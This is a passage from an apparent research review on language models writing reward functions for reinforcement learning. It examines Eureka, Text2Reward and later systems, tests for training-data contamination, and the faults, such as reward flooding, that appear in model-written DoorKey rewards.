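To fill in V*, an author must know where the wall is, that walls block movement, and how long the shortest path around it is. A reward function could compute that length with a path search, but the search would need a rule for which cell each move leads to, so the reward function would contain a small simulator. The distance reward needs only two positions and the assumption that closer is better.

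Even V* leaves out much of T. If bumping into the wall ended the episode, V* would be the same, because an agent that acts optimally never bumps into it. A perfect shaping reward can therefore show that its author knew the consequences of good actions, but it gives little evidence that the author knew the consequences of other actions.

Other rewards fall between these extremes and contain a few facts about the environment. One experiment that Klassen describes uses an open grid in which each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1. The potential is −(distance to the goal)/0.8, which uses a transition probability to estimate the total reward remaining. However, dividing every distance by 0.8 doesn't change which of two cells has the higher potential.

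In another experiment, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential rises with each flag, so whoever wrote it had to know the order and roughly how long the whole trip takes. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew on similar knowledge when it wrote bonuses for the key and the door in DoorKey, although the names of the objects already suggest which comes first.

### Eureka's search for rewards

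The best-known early system for writing rewards with a language model is Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built around GPT-4, then the leading model. It works as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that defines the observations. The prompt combines this code with a description of the task, such as "to make the ant run forward as fast as possible". It leaves out any existing reward code and the internals of the simulation. GPT-4 therefore sees the names of state variables, such as `fingertip_pos`, but not the code that computes how the robot and its surroundings move.
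2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
3. For each candidate that runs, a new agent trains in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator. A separate task score, which the candidate cannot change, measures how well the agent does.
4. Eureka selects the candidate with the highest score. It sends GPT-4 this reward function and a summary of how the score and each term of the reward changed during training.
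5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 revised candidates, and the cycle repeats.

Each run has five iterations, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per task. That comes to 400 candidate reward functions for every task.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of simulated hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks. That figure probably includes ties, because in their breakdown Eureka did as well or better on 24 of the 29 tasks, which is also 83%.

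The average normalized improvement was 52%. For most of the simpler robots, the normalized score is

(Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|,

where each name stands for the task score of an agent trained on that reward, and "Sparse" is the task score itself used as a reward. A result equal to the human one scores 1. Because Eureka did far better than both alternatives on a few tasks, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

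In one published example, GPT-4 revised a reward for a hand that turns an object. The first version summed two terms, one for the error in the object's rotation and one for the distance between the fingertips and the object. GPT-4 then changed a constant from 20 to 30, passed the distance through an exponential, and added a penalty for turning too fast. None of this code computes how a finger's push would move the object. The reward depends on being in a good state rather than on moving to a better one, so it isn't potential-based. Rewards of this kind can lead to reward flooding, in which frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

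The penalty also wrongly shrinks as the object turns faster. It applies once the object's angular speed exceeds 0.5, and it equals exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). Before weighting, it is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and less than 0.01 at 1.5. Eureka's search scores each reward function as a whole, so a faulty term can remain if the other terms work well enough.

### The shares of the model and the simulator

Ma and colleagues give reasons to think GPT-4 hadn't memorized the reward functions it wrote. Even so, when a new reward function trains a robot successfully, the prompt or the simulator may have contributed as well as the model.

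The prompt sometimes gave GPT-4 a large part of the answer. For the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the extracted code included the current and previous values of a variable named `potentials`, which equals minus the distance to a target divided by the length of a time step. Subtracting the previous value from the current one gives the speed at which the robot approaches the target. The task was to run as fast as possible, so this speed is the main term of a good reward.

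In the first iteration, even Eureka's best candidates led to worse results on average than the human rewards. Eureka overtook them only after GPT-4 revised its code using training results from the simulator. Ma and colleagues also found that two iterations with 16 candidates each produced better rewards than 32 first attempts, on both groups of tasks, so GPT-4 was using the training results to improve its code and not just benefiting from repeated sampling.

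In another comparison, GPT-4 received the task score during training but no information about the separate reward terms. The average normalized score on the nine simpler robots fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger for robots with more joints and sensors. This figure understates the simulator's contribution because the reduced version still trained agents on every candidate reward function and selected the best one.

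The feedback is mostly about how a learning algorithm responds to a reward. GPT-4's instructions advise it to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop a term whose value hardly changes during training. A programmer could follow this advice without understanding how the robot moves. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently with another learning algorithm or other settings. A good reward designer therefore has to predict how the algorithm will behave, which takes experience of reinforcement learning as well as knowledge of T.

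The search also passes little information about T to the reward function. Selecting one of 16 candidates conveys at most four bits, so five selections convey at most 20. The training statistics add more, but most of the simulator's information about hands and objects goes into the agent's policy, which learns over a great many simulated steps to turn the object.

When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5, results got worse but still matched or exceeded those from human-written rewards on most of the simpler robots. The search made up for part of the difference in model quality.

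Eureka could also start from a human reward and improve it. On all the hand tasks that Ma and colleagues selected for this test, the improved reward beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. They suggest that people know which state variables matter, which is mostly common sense, but are less skilled at turning those variables into a reward. This would explain how a model could outperform experts without knowing more about the physics.

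People supplied further knowledge for Eureka's most famous demonstration, in which a simulated hand spins a pen. GPT-4 wrote the reward, but the researchers split the task in two because agents trained on spinning from the start didn't complete a single cycle. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then to turn it through a fixed sequence of them.

### Rewards written in a single attempt

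The rewards a model writes before any agent has trained can show what the model itself contributes. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents the closest counterpart to Eureka, a system tested mainly with GPT-4. Experts first describe the environment as a set of Python classes, which list the robot's parts, the objects and their properties. The prompt also includes functions for calculating distances and rotations and, in some versions, a verified reward function from a similar task. GPT-4 then writes the reward and uses error messages to revise the code until it runs.

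On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, agents trained on rewards written by GPT-4 did about as well as those trained on expert-written rewards, or better. GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements by simulated robots, including a backflip for a one-legged hopper. Xie and colleagues watched videos of the trained robots and judged that they succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts.

Single attempts can thus work well without a search. But the experts had already picked out the relevant quantities and named them clearly, and people could give feedback after watching a trained robot. In Xie and colleagues' introductory example, a robot has to push a chair to a marked position. The user's feedback is to keep the chair standing, so the reward code's penalty for tilting it may come from that feedback rather than from knowledge of what happens when somebody pushes a chair.

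Leaving something out of a reward can improve it. In one door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the final stage of the expert reward, in which the robot steadies the door. The agent learned faster with the simpler reward and finished the task in a slightly different way.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, measured how much such help matters. They had two models write reward code for robot-arm tasks, with and without background knowledge about the functions of the environment. The success rates of the trained agents were:

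| Model that wrote the reward | Without background knowledge | With background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 76% |

Neither a strong model nor the extra knowledge was enough alone. GPT-4o could evidently use information about the environment that it couldn't supply itself, which fits rule translation better than rule inference. In a version where the agent saw only camera images, GPT-4o's code led to 0% success without an expert demonstration in the prompt and 79% with one.

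These models date from 2023 and 2024, but later models have also needed help. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks of their own design. The model had to write both the reward function and a function that turns the simulator's raw state into the agent's observations. Their system, LIMEN, produces 30 designs in sequence, training agents on each one and showing the model earlier designs with their results. For comparison, Jaswal and colleagues drew 30 independent designs per task from the same model, without feedback.

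| Task | Mean of 30 single attempts | Best design from the search | The same design, retrained ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object beside another in a grid | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| The same in four rooms, with an object that changes | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Keep a four-legged robot in place despite pushes | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |
| Follow a moving target with a robot arm | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |

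The second column of results overstates the search's performance, because it reports the best of 30 noisy scores. The retrained results for the two robots are lower. In the grids, retraining also used more steps. But even the best single attempt scored far below the design found by search on every task. The search was also unreliable. Of four further searches on the four-room task, one found a design with 69% success and three stayed below 10%.

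These figures are much lower than the 58.3% that Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged with single attempts at DoorKey, but the comparison favors DoorKey, whose designers had already defined the observations. When Jaswal and colleagues let the search change only the reward, success on the first grid task reached 19%. Searching over observations alone reached 99%, so the main obstacle there was what the agent could see. For the robot arm, however, searching over observations alone gave 0%, and searching over rewards alone gave 70%. The failures of single attempts are therefore evidence about reward writing mainly in the robot tasks.

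Some of the search's improvements didn't require a better grasp of T. An early reward for the four-legged robot gave credit for staying near the starting point only when the robot was upright, so the robot got no guidance about position until it had learned to stand. A later design removed this condition, which encouraged the robot to recover even while it was unsteady. Together with some new observations, this change raised success from 32% to 55%. The earlier reward was consistent with the robot's physics but left out a signal that would have helped the robot while it was still learning.

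In the four-room grid, agents usually succeeded when trained on a reward without the information in V*. The best design rewards each reduction in distance to the next object, and the published excerpt contains no path search. This reward has the same weakness as the distance reward in the wall example, but the agents explored enough to find the doorways themselves. The task also had an unusual rule that a blue pyramid turns into a green ball when the agent picks it up. The reward function correctly checks for the ball, but the task's description states the rule, so Claude only had to translate it into code.

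Jaswal and colleagues also retrained agents in altered versions of the robot tasks, with the same reward and observation functions. When pushes on the four-legged robot were twice as strong, its success fell from 50.3% to 17.8%. When the arm's target moved faster, success fell only from 53.9% to 45.1%. Some of this loss must come from the tasks being harder. The agents could still learn, as we would expect if the reward mostly describes the goal and each agent learns the new dynamics for itself.

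A conventional optimizer can also do part of the work of reward design. In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Mo (2026) had a language model write the separate terms of a reward and used Bayesian optimization to set their weights and other constants. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which values to try next. On Eureka's 20 two-handed tasks, Mo reports an average success rate of 65.6%, compared with 55.3% for Eureka, 45.9% for the human rewards and 10.4% for a reward given only on success. On the simpler robots, the optimizer found good values 35% faster than the language model did when it tuned them itself. Good values for these weights and constants depend closely on the dynamics and the learning algorithm, and here the optimizer found them through trials in the simulator.

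### Preferences that track the value function

A model can also provide a reward without writing any code. Klissarov and colleagues showed a language model pairs of observations and asked which one showed more progress towards the goal. They then trained a small network r to reproduce the answers, using the formula

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = e^r(o₁) / (e^r(o₁) + e^r(o₂)).

The agent used this network's output as its reward. On the robot-arm tasks, agents reached 72% success with preferences from PaliGemma, a small open model that can process images. That is close to the result for GPT-4o's code with background knowledge.

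In a grid world like DoorKey, the reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. An agent trained on this reward learned in a fraction of the steps needed by one rewarded only at the goal.

Klissarov and colleagues then compared such rewards with the value functions of agents at different stages of training. In three domains, the correlation grew as the agents improved, and these rewards correlated with the value functions more strongly than the environment's own reward did. For the word game Wordle, they wrote a near-optimal player and estimated its value function by playing out many games. The model's preferences correlated almost perfectly with this estimate.

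Since V* depends on T, this is better evidence of knowledge about the environment than a working distance reward would be. But a model can rank states without predicting transitions. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word and sees green for each letter in the right place, yellow for a letter that belongs elsewhere and black for a letter that isn't in the word. A board with four green letters is usually better than a board with one. Anybody who has read about the game could rank the two boards without working out what the next guess will reveal.

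Direct tests of prediction gave weaker results. When Klissarov and colleagues asked a model to generate the next observation, it was right 65% of the time in a set of simple web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack, a complex dungeon game. Nobody could reliably predict the colours in Wordle, because they depend on a hidden word. The web tasks are deterministic and the agent can see their full state, so the errors there are stronger evidence that the model predicts dynamics poorly.

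Klissarov and colleagues separated the two abilities more clearly with Eldrow, a variant of Wordle in which they changed the meaning of the colours. The model's preferences correlated very poorly with the optimal value function, but the correlation recovered when the prompt included hints about the new rules.

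## Whether generated reward code is recalled from training data

Researchers have published reward functions for simulated ants, humanoids and robot hands for years, so a language model could write a good one by reproducing code from its training data. Ma and colleagues gave three arguments that GPT-4 had not done this when it wrote rewards for Eureka: the benchmarks were too recent to be in its training data, its rewards behaved differently from the human-written ones, and one of its rewards trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, which nobody had managed before.

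### The age of the benchmarks

Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned much about these tasks from the internet, because its training data ended in September 2021 and both sets of tasks came out around that time or later.

The second premise is secure for the 20 two-handed tasks, which date from 2022, but weaker for the nine simpler robots. The paper that introduced their simulator, Isaac Gym, appeared in August 2021, so for these robots the argument depends on people having written little about the tasks in the month that followed.

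Even if both premises hold, they only rule out copying from these benchmarks, and many of the robots are older than the benchmarks. OpenAI's Gym, a 2016 collection of environments, already had a Humanoid with a public reward function that rewards forward speed and staying upright and penalizes effort. In one Eureka run on Isaac Gym's Humanoid, GPT-4 rewarded speed and torso height, then added a penalty for energy use in the next iteration. It could have derived this combination from the task, but the same combination could also have appeared many times in its training data from before September 2021.

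Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka on the older Gym Humanoid, where the date argument doesn't apply. The robot reached a speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one. The official reward was very probably in GPT-4's training data, but copying it would not have made the robot faster.

The argument does not hold at all for later models. *RF-Agent* reports new runs of Eureka with versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o from July and August 2024. By then, both benchmarks had been public for about two years or more, and the Eureka paper, which prints several of its rewards in full, had been out since October 2023. These models may therefore have trained on the benchmarks and the paper, including the printed rewards.

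Exposure doesn't guarantee recall, however. On seven Isaac Gym tasks, with up to 80 candidate rewards for each, Eureka averaged a normalized score of 0.63 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.00 with GPT-4o. The benchmark's own rewards score 1, so GPT-4o-mini would have done better by copying them.

### Weak correlation with the human rewards

Two reward functions can look different and still do the same thing, for example if one is a copy with new variable names. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the numbers the functions produce. They trained an agent on a Eureka reward, collected every transition from the training run, and scored each transition with both the Eureka reward and the human one. Then they computed the Pearson correlation,

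r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two rewards for transition i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The result is 1 if one reward is a positive linear rescaling of the other, and near 0 if they have no linear relation.

On the Isaac Gym tasks, most Eureka rewards correlated weakly with the human rewards and outperformed them. A few correlated negatively. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer, one reward had a correlation of −0.30 and a normalized score of 11.98. Ma and colleagues infer that GPT-4 was not reproducing the human rewards in a different form, and that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design.

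The inference about copying is reasonable, but it covers only one reference reward per task. GPT-4 could have recalled a reward for the same kind of robot from another simulator, and that reward might also correlate weakly with Isaac Gym's.

A low correlation needn't reflect a new idea either. The main term of the drawer reward is exp(20 × opening). It reaches about 2,440 when the drawer is open far enough to count as a success, while the other two terms never exceed 1. If the drawer's positions were spread evenly over that range, this term's correlation with position would be only 0.76, even though the term always increases with position. Putting a familiar quantity in an exponential can therefore lower r this much, though it doesn't explain a negative r. Potential-based shaping can also change r without changing the optimal policy.

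In another case, a reward for turning an object in a simulated hand had a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45. A strange formula may have contributed to this result. Simulators store an orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. The dot product d of the object's quaternion and the goal's is therefore 1 or −1 when they match, and 0 when they are half a turn apart. GPT-4's code replaces d with min(d, 1 − d) and gives more reward for smaller values. A match with d = 1 then earns the same as an error of half a turn, and a match with d = −1 earns the most. A copy of a working reward wouldn't contain this formula, so it is decent evidence against verbatim recall, but poor evidence of a new design principle.

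Eureka's search can also produce a weak correlation by itself. When Ma and colleagues started a run from the human-written reward for pouring water from a kettle, one round of revision raised success from 11% to 91%. A run that began with a recalled reward could likewise end with a very different one. Separating the model's effect from the search's would require the correlations for GPT-4's first attempts, but Ma and colleagues published averages by task, not by iteration.

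The quality of GPT-4's first attempts is more informative. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine learning engineering, points out that a model can recall a memorized answer without feedback, so a single attempt should do about as well as many revisions. GPT-4's first rewards were worse on average than the human-written ones, which suggests that it hadn't memorized the human rewards. It might still have recalled older rewards that needed adjusting to the new simulator.

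The correlations were also lower for robots with more joints and for tasks less common in the research literature. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards for hard tasks are further from optimal, which leaves more room for different and better ones. Recall from training data would produce the same pattern, because common tasks have more published rewards to reproduce.

### Pen spinning

The pen-spinning argument is that nobody had trained a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, so GPT-4's training data contained no reward for the task and GPT-4 must have written a new one.

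The new behaviour didn't require a new reward. Ma and colleagues used Isaac Gym's existing hand environment, kept its physics settings, and replaced the cube with a pen model already in the software's files. GPT-4 had to write a reward for turning the pen to a target orientation. The first stage of training used random targets exactly as the original cube task did, and the second stage used a fixed sequence of targets with the same reward.

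A reward for turning a cube to any orientation may well work for a pen, because it mainly compares the object's current orientation with the target. OpenAI researchers had published work on turning objects in a robot hand by 2020, so GPT-4's training data could have included such rewards. The new parts were the sequence of targets, which people chose, and the policy, which the agent learned in the simulator.

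### Two invented tasks for the Ant

*RF-Agent* addresses the problem by inventing tasks, on the grounds that common reward functions might be in the training data. RF-Agent resembles Eureka, but it keeps all its attempts in a tree and uses a search algorithm to decide which of them to develop further. Both tasks use Isaac Gym's Ant, a four-legged robot that normally has to run forward:

- Lie down: the ant must roll onto its back, with its feet pointing at the sky, as quickly and stably as possible.
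- Patrol and return: the ant must run to a checkpoint, turn around and come back to where it started.

The comparison included Eureka and Revolve, which keeps a population of rewards and combines parts of the good ones. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini and could try up to 80 rewards per task. The table shows the average success score, from 0 to 1, and its standard deviation.

| Task | Reward for success only | Eureka | Revolve | RF-Agent |
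|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie down | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.59 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.08 |
| Patrol and return | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |

It's unlikely that anyone had published a reward for an ant that lies on its back, so the results suggest that the systems probably don't depend on recalling whole functions. They could still have recombined parts of rewards from their training data. Rewards for walking robots often include a term for keeping the body upright, and reversing its sign gives most of a reward for lying belly-up. The patrol task needs an ordinary distance reward twice, with a different target for each part of the trip. Its success test uses variables named `task_phase` and `dist_to_start`, which suggests that the modified environment already tracked which part of the trip was under way.

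The model's share of the success is also unclear. With the same model and number of attempts, the patrol score ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 depending on the search method, and there are no separate scores for first attempts.

The main limitation for the question of dynamics is that only the goals were new. The ant's body and the physics were those of the standard environment, so the dynamics T hadn't changed. A model that knew nothing about how the ant's legs move its body could still have written both rewards and relied on training to produce the movement.

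Klissarov and colleagues expect results like these in their overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which covers methods that divide a task into reusable skills. They think it is reasonable to assume that language models can write custom variations of reward code for other behaviours, because reward code for simulated robots is on the internet. They don't test this assumption, but it fits the Ant results well. It also fits the low success of single attempts on the tasks that Jaswal and colleagues designed themselves, although those tasks may simply have been harder.

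### How researchers measure contamination

The arguments so far are indirect, but researchers can also try to measure contamination, which is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in the training data.

The most direct way to check for recall is to search the training data. Researchers cut a test item into overlapping sequences of, for example, ten tokens and look for exact matches. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents an index for running such searches at the scale of the internet. The searches found several ways that test items leak into training data. Some benchmarks take their items from the web, and blogs and papers quote items as examples, much as the Eureka paper prints its rewards. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of programs with machine-checkable proofs, ran a ten-token search and concluded that its own programs were absent from public training corpora.

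Searching the training data for copies of generated code requires access to the data, which developers often keep confidential, as Li (2023) notes in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*. Exact matching also misses copies with renamed variables or rearranged control flow. *RecreationWorld* (2026) reports little line-by-line overlap between applications rebuilt by AI agents and the original source code, but its comparison can't detect memorized programs altered in these ways.

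Verbatim completion can test for memorization without access to the training data. The tester gives the model the first part of an item and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this test to argue that the Qwen2.5 models had been trained on popular mathematics benchmarks. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, one Qwen2.5 model completed 54.6% of the problems exactly.

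In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) found with seven models that the test gives both false positives and false negatives. When the models saw the first 80% of each problem from a contest held after they had all been trained, they still completed 6.2% of the problems exactly, because such problems often end in a short request like "Find m+n". These false positives disappeared when the models saw 60% or less. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives other examples of predictable text, such as a list of dates and weekdays. Anand also found that models fine-tuned from heavily contaminated ones showed almost no recall, so a clean result doesn't rule out contamination in an earlier model.

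Reward code would produce many false positives of this kind. Eureka's prompt gives a sample first line for the function and requires the function to return a total and a dictionary of terms. The sample line and the decorator above it come to ten tokens when split at spaces, so a ten-token search could match two independently written functions that have the same inputs. A completion test would need to stop well before the end of the function and check whether unrelated models produce the same continuation.

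Date splits compare a model's results on items from before and after its training cut-off. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) did this with programming problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, websites that have added problems over many years. If a model does much worse on the later problems and they are no harder, it probably saw the earlier ones in training. Eureka's date argument lacks this comparison because the Gym Humanoid is its only task that clearly predates the cut-off.

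Proof that a model has memorized code doesn't show that it uses that code to solve tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests coding agents on real software projects, and nearly all the code predates the models' training cut-offs. In a completion test, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 of the reference changes exactly. When it worked on the same tasks as an agent, its solutions contained on average 20% of the lines in those changes. Across ten models, solutions that closely resembled the reference were no more likely to pass than those that differed most.

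### Contamination tests on reinforcement learning environments

Researchers have applied parts of this toolkit to simulators. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) compares model-written simulators with the originals by inspection. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the generated code repeated constants from implementations available online, but the logic of its `step()` function was different. General physics doesn't determine constants such as the pole's length, so unless the prompt states them, a model has to recall them, guess them, or infer them from data. Recall can therefore supply correct knowledge of T for a familiar environment, but it would not help if someone changed the pole.

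*Agent2World* (2025) reports no matches in a ten-token search for 18 reinforcement learning environments, but the search covered the web pages that its system retrieved while writing the simulators, not the model's training data. Finding no matches also doesn't show that the model worked out the rules of a task itself. In the system's published example, the task is CliffWalking, a grid in which the agent must avoid a cliff. Before any code was written, a language model with web access produced a report that stated the size of the grid, the effect of every action, the penalty of 100 for stepping off the cliff and the square to which the agent then returns. The model that wrote the simulator only had to translate these rules into code.

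No one appears to have published a corpus search or a completion test for the reward functions of Isaac Gym or similar benchmarks. The correlations Ma and colleagues computed are the closest substitute. Researchers have tested whether models recognize MiniGrid under changed names, but a model can recognize an environment without reproducing code for it.

A proper test is feasible with a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo-2, whose full corpus Anand searched. Researchers could have the model write first-attempt rewards for the Ant, search the corpus for their distinctive lines, and compute their correlations with every published Ant reward found there instead of just one. The result might not carry over to stronger models with private data, which may memorize more but may also rely less on memorization.

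## What the faults in generated reward code show

A language model can write working reward code by recalling it or by combining familiar parts, so working code is weak evidence that it models the task's dynamics. A fault can be more informative because it shows a consequence of the code that the model either did not predict or did not check.

### A bonus for holding the key

Suppose a reward function for DoorKey gives 0.2 for every step on which the agent holds the key. Holding it for 100 steps yields 20, whereas reaching the goal yields at most 1 and ends the episode. In this extreme case of reward flooding, the agent learns to pick up the key and turn in place.

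The fault depends on both the code and the dynamics, so reading the code alone would not reveal it. To foresee it, an author has to work out what an optimizer will do under T. Here, nothing takes the key away, turning carries no penalty, and only the goal or the step limit ends the episode. If the key crumbled after four steps, long enough to reach a nearby door, the same line of code would yield at most 0.8, less than the reward for reaching the goal.

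An author can also avoid flooding without any forecast, by following the common rule of rewarding each milestone only once. Potential-based shaping prevents flooding too, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that neither Eureka nor Text2Reward uses it. The absence of flooding is therefore weak evidence that a forecast shaped the code, and flooding is stronger evidence that none did.

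Claude Haiku 4.5 made a subtler version of this mistake. Its DoorKey function, shown in part in the background section, also gave a reward of 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key and the door was still shut. For an agent at the locked door on step 20, with the goal ten steps beyond it, waiting until time runs out would yield an undiscounted reward of about 3.6, even after a penalty that the function applies late in the episode. Opening the door and walking to the goal would yield about 1.2.

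However, Wang and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which makes an endless stream of 0.01 worth only 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. Going to the goal is worth about 1.1, so opening the door is still the best policy, but only by a small margin. An agent that has never reached the goal has learned only that opening the door means giving up a stream worth nearly 1 for a single bonus of 0.25. In a trial run of 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. Predicting this result requires knowing the dynamics and the discount factor, and having some idea of the order in which a learner discovers things.

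### Results in 13 environments

Wang and colleagues tested nine MiniGrid puzzles and four simulated robot tasks. In the reward functions that Haiku wrote from a basic prompt, they found two recurring faults, reward flooding and misunderstandings of the environment's semantics or interface. Haiku mixed up MiniGrid's action numbers, for example, or read data fields that the documentation doesn't mention. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

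They then tried to repair the functions automatically. After each trial run, a script applied simple rules. If the agent's average reward was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 0.2, the script reported reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task. If both were below 0.1, it reported that the shaping was too weak. Haiku received its own code, the results and these warnings, and could revise the function up to three times before the full training of 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

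| Environment | No shaping | Single attempt by Haiku | After refinement | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In LavaGap, where the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava, Haiku's rewards did worse than no shaping. The human-written reward also did worse than none in FourRooms, so such a result isn't strong evidence that a model lacks foresight. A poor score also doesn't show what is wrong with a reward. *RHyVE* (2026) found that a reward that looks weak while the agent is unskilled can become useful later, so some runs may have failed because of when the reward was used.

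The DoorKey improvement is well supported. In the run with the bonus for holding the key, Haiku removed that bonus in its first revision, and success in the trial runs rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%. The final function reached 99% after full training. Extra training doesn't explain such gains, since agents without shaping reached only 4.7% with as many episodes as the whole refinement process used.

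The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% should be treated with more caution. In this puzzle the agent has to find a key in one room to get at an object locked in another. Wang and colleagues reran their standard procedure several times for other comparisons, with three to five runs each, and the averages ranged from 35% to 71%, so the higher figure was probably lucky. Longer training also accounts for part of the gain, since single-attempt rewards reached 54.8% with the larger number of episodes.

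Some faults don't show up in scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind under equal training budgets. Li and colleagues report that in the paper's walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another system they describe, a reward meant to make a robot fold a chair encouraged it to unfold the chair. The error may have come from misjudging how the chair moves, or just from misreading which direction of a joint counts as folded.

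### Missing dynamics, misread interfaces and careless coding

The chair example, like many of Haiku's faults, has three possible explanations. A model might not represent what the environment and the learner will do. It might represent that well enough but misread the interface. Or it might have the knowledge it needs but fail to apply it while writing, in which case a general warning should be enough to repair the code.

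The interface explanation is the easiest to test. Wang and colleagues wrote a fuller prompt that documents all seven actions, the observations and every available data field. With this prompt, an automatic check found no invalid action numbers or undocumented fields in any first or final function from three models. Thin documentation therefore explains those errors, but not every failure. The prompt also warned against the known faults, yet Haiku's single attempts at DoorKey still averaged only 79.2%, with a standard deviation of 41.8 points.

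More information about the environment doesn't always help. The standard interface includes short descriptions of events, such as "opened door". When Wang and colleagues removed them, refined rewards did about as well on DoorKey (94.4%, against 96.6% with the descriptions) and better on KeyCorridor (86.8% against 55.2%). Haiku seems to have written overly specific code around the descriptions. But the KeyCorridor comparison used only five runs per condition, and the 31.6-point gap is no larger than the gaps between reruns of the same procedure. The safer conclusion is that Haiku could recognize progress from the agent's position and what the agent was carrying.

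Wang and colleagues trained agents on five reward functions, using the same five random seeds for each, to separate the contribution of the reward functions' author from luck in training. The table splits the variance in the 25 results.

| Task | Choice of reward function | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
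| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The estimates are rough, and even the DoorKey figure has a 95% interval from 66% to 100%. Still, the DoorKey functions clearly differed in quality, although the same model wrote them from the same prompt. If Haiku had a fixed false belief about keys or doors, the same fault would probably appear every time. The variation fits better with careless coding, or with heuristics that the model applies inconsistently. Such erratic errors count against understanding by the test that Queloz and Beckmann propose.

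Other controls varied the feedback. When Haiku received only the numerical results and a request to improve the function, DoorKey reached 68.6% and KeyCorridor 11.5%. Adding a fixed list of common faults raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. The full procedure, which also diagnosed the particular function, reached 97.6% and 86.7%, but these last increases could be due to chance.

The control shows that the missing piece was general and easy to state, but it can't show whether Haiku already had that piece and neglected it. The fixed list contains the action numbers and advice against very small bonuses and bonuses for every step. Because it repairs so much without any information about what keys and doors do, it looks like good evidence for careless coding. But the advice about bonuses is the conclusion of a forecast about learning agents, and a model can follow it without being able to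 make the forecast.

The two locomotion tasks have no success signal, so the script recorded zero success and falsely warned of reward hacking every time. Haiku responded by removing terms that had been helping, which hints that it could not predict their effect. A human engineer who could predict it might have ignored the warning, though the prompt presented the warning as a diagnosis to act on.

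Wang and colleagues also ran the fuller prompt with stronger models. Each refinement started from the same function as the single attempt beside it.

| Model and task | Single attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5, DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
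| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

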